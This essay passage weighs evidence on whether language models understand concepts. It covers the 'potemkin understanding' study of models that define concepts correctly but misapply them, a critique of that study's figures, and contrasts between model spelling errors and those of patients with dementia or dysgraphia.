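Mancoridis and colleagues offer much more direct evidence about conceptual understanding. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the villages that were only façades.

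Mancoridis and colleagues begin their argument with how we test people. A person who can explain a haiku can usually recognise one and write one, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake in the definition and in every poem. Examiners can therefore learn a lot from a few well-chosen questions, which the researchers call a "keystone" set.

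They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each possible example or definition as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *S* is the keystone set. For any interpretation that a person might have:

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. If a model can answer them correctly and still misinterpret the concept, the same questions can't be used to test whether models understand it.

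Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often language models define a concept correctly but fail to apply it. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time both when producing an example and when editing one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples. The paper reports this last figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that a score of 1 is equivalent to guessing.

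A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The critic also points out that the study had no human comparison group, so nobody knows how often people would make the same errors. Both objections are fair and weaken the claim that no human would answer as the models did. But the critic wrongly halves all the error rates to undo the paper's doubling. The paper doubled only the classification scores, so the 40% failure rates for producing and editing examples are correct as reported.

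Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a correct definition alone may not be enough to show understanding. When they also required correct answers to some classification questions, the models did only modestly better on further questions. This makes it less likely that memorised definitions explain the whole problem. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, so failure rates may be much lower in current ones.

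Some of the failures may have more to do with the form of words than with concepts. To write an ABAB poem or a haiku, a model needs information about sounds and syllables, which tokens don't show directly. It might understand the rhyme scheme and still choose a word that doesn't rhyme, as AN could understand "kangaroo" without being able to write it. Trouble with the form of words can't explain the errors in game theory and psychology, where sounds and letters hardly matter. Those errors are much better evidence against understanding than miscounting the letters in "strawberry", because they involve using the concept itself.

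The keystone argument also applies to failures. If models can succeed on a human test without understanding, they may also fail one for reasons that would be very unusual in a person. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is therefore weaker evidence about a model's understanding than about a literate adult's.

### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

Most of the patients in the case reports and dementia studies learned to read and write long before they became ill. They had seen "yacht" as five letters, and many had spelled such words correctly for decades. Language models receive text as tokens and have to learn the letters indirectly. A model that can't spell a word may therefore never have learned the spelling, whereas a patient with dysgraphia has usually lost it or can no longer retrieve it. An adult who speaks fluently but never went to school is in some ways a closer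 comparison, although that person could use the sound of a word to help learn its spelling.

Researchers also know that the patients once understood ordinary words, so they only have to find out how much understanding remains. They can't assume that a model ever understood those words. AN's case refutes the claim that understanding a word guarantees spelling it correctly, but it doesn't show that any model understands the words it misspells.

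Judging whether a model understands a concept also requires different evidence than judging whether a person does. AN's remarks about the kangaroo were good evidence because someone who had forgotten the animal would be very unlikely to make them. A model could learn to make the same remarks from text about kangaroos and, if Bender and Koller are right, could do so without understanding them. Researchers therefore need to ask models new questions that they can't answer with familiar phrases, and check whether they use the concept consistently.

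Meaning may also affect spelling differently in people and models. People with semantic dementia probably misspell irregular words because they are losing the meanings, but there was no sign of a similar link in the experiments that improved models' letter skills. If a patient who always wrote "yacht" begins to write "yot", a doctor has good reason to test whether the patient still knows what a yacht is. When a model makes the same error, it makes more sense to start by checking how it handles letters.
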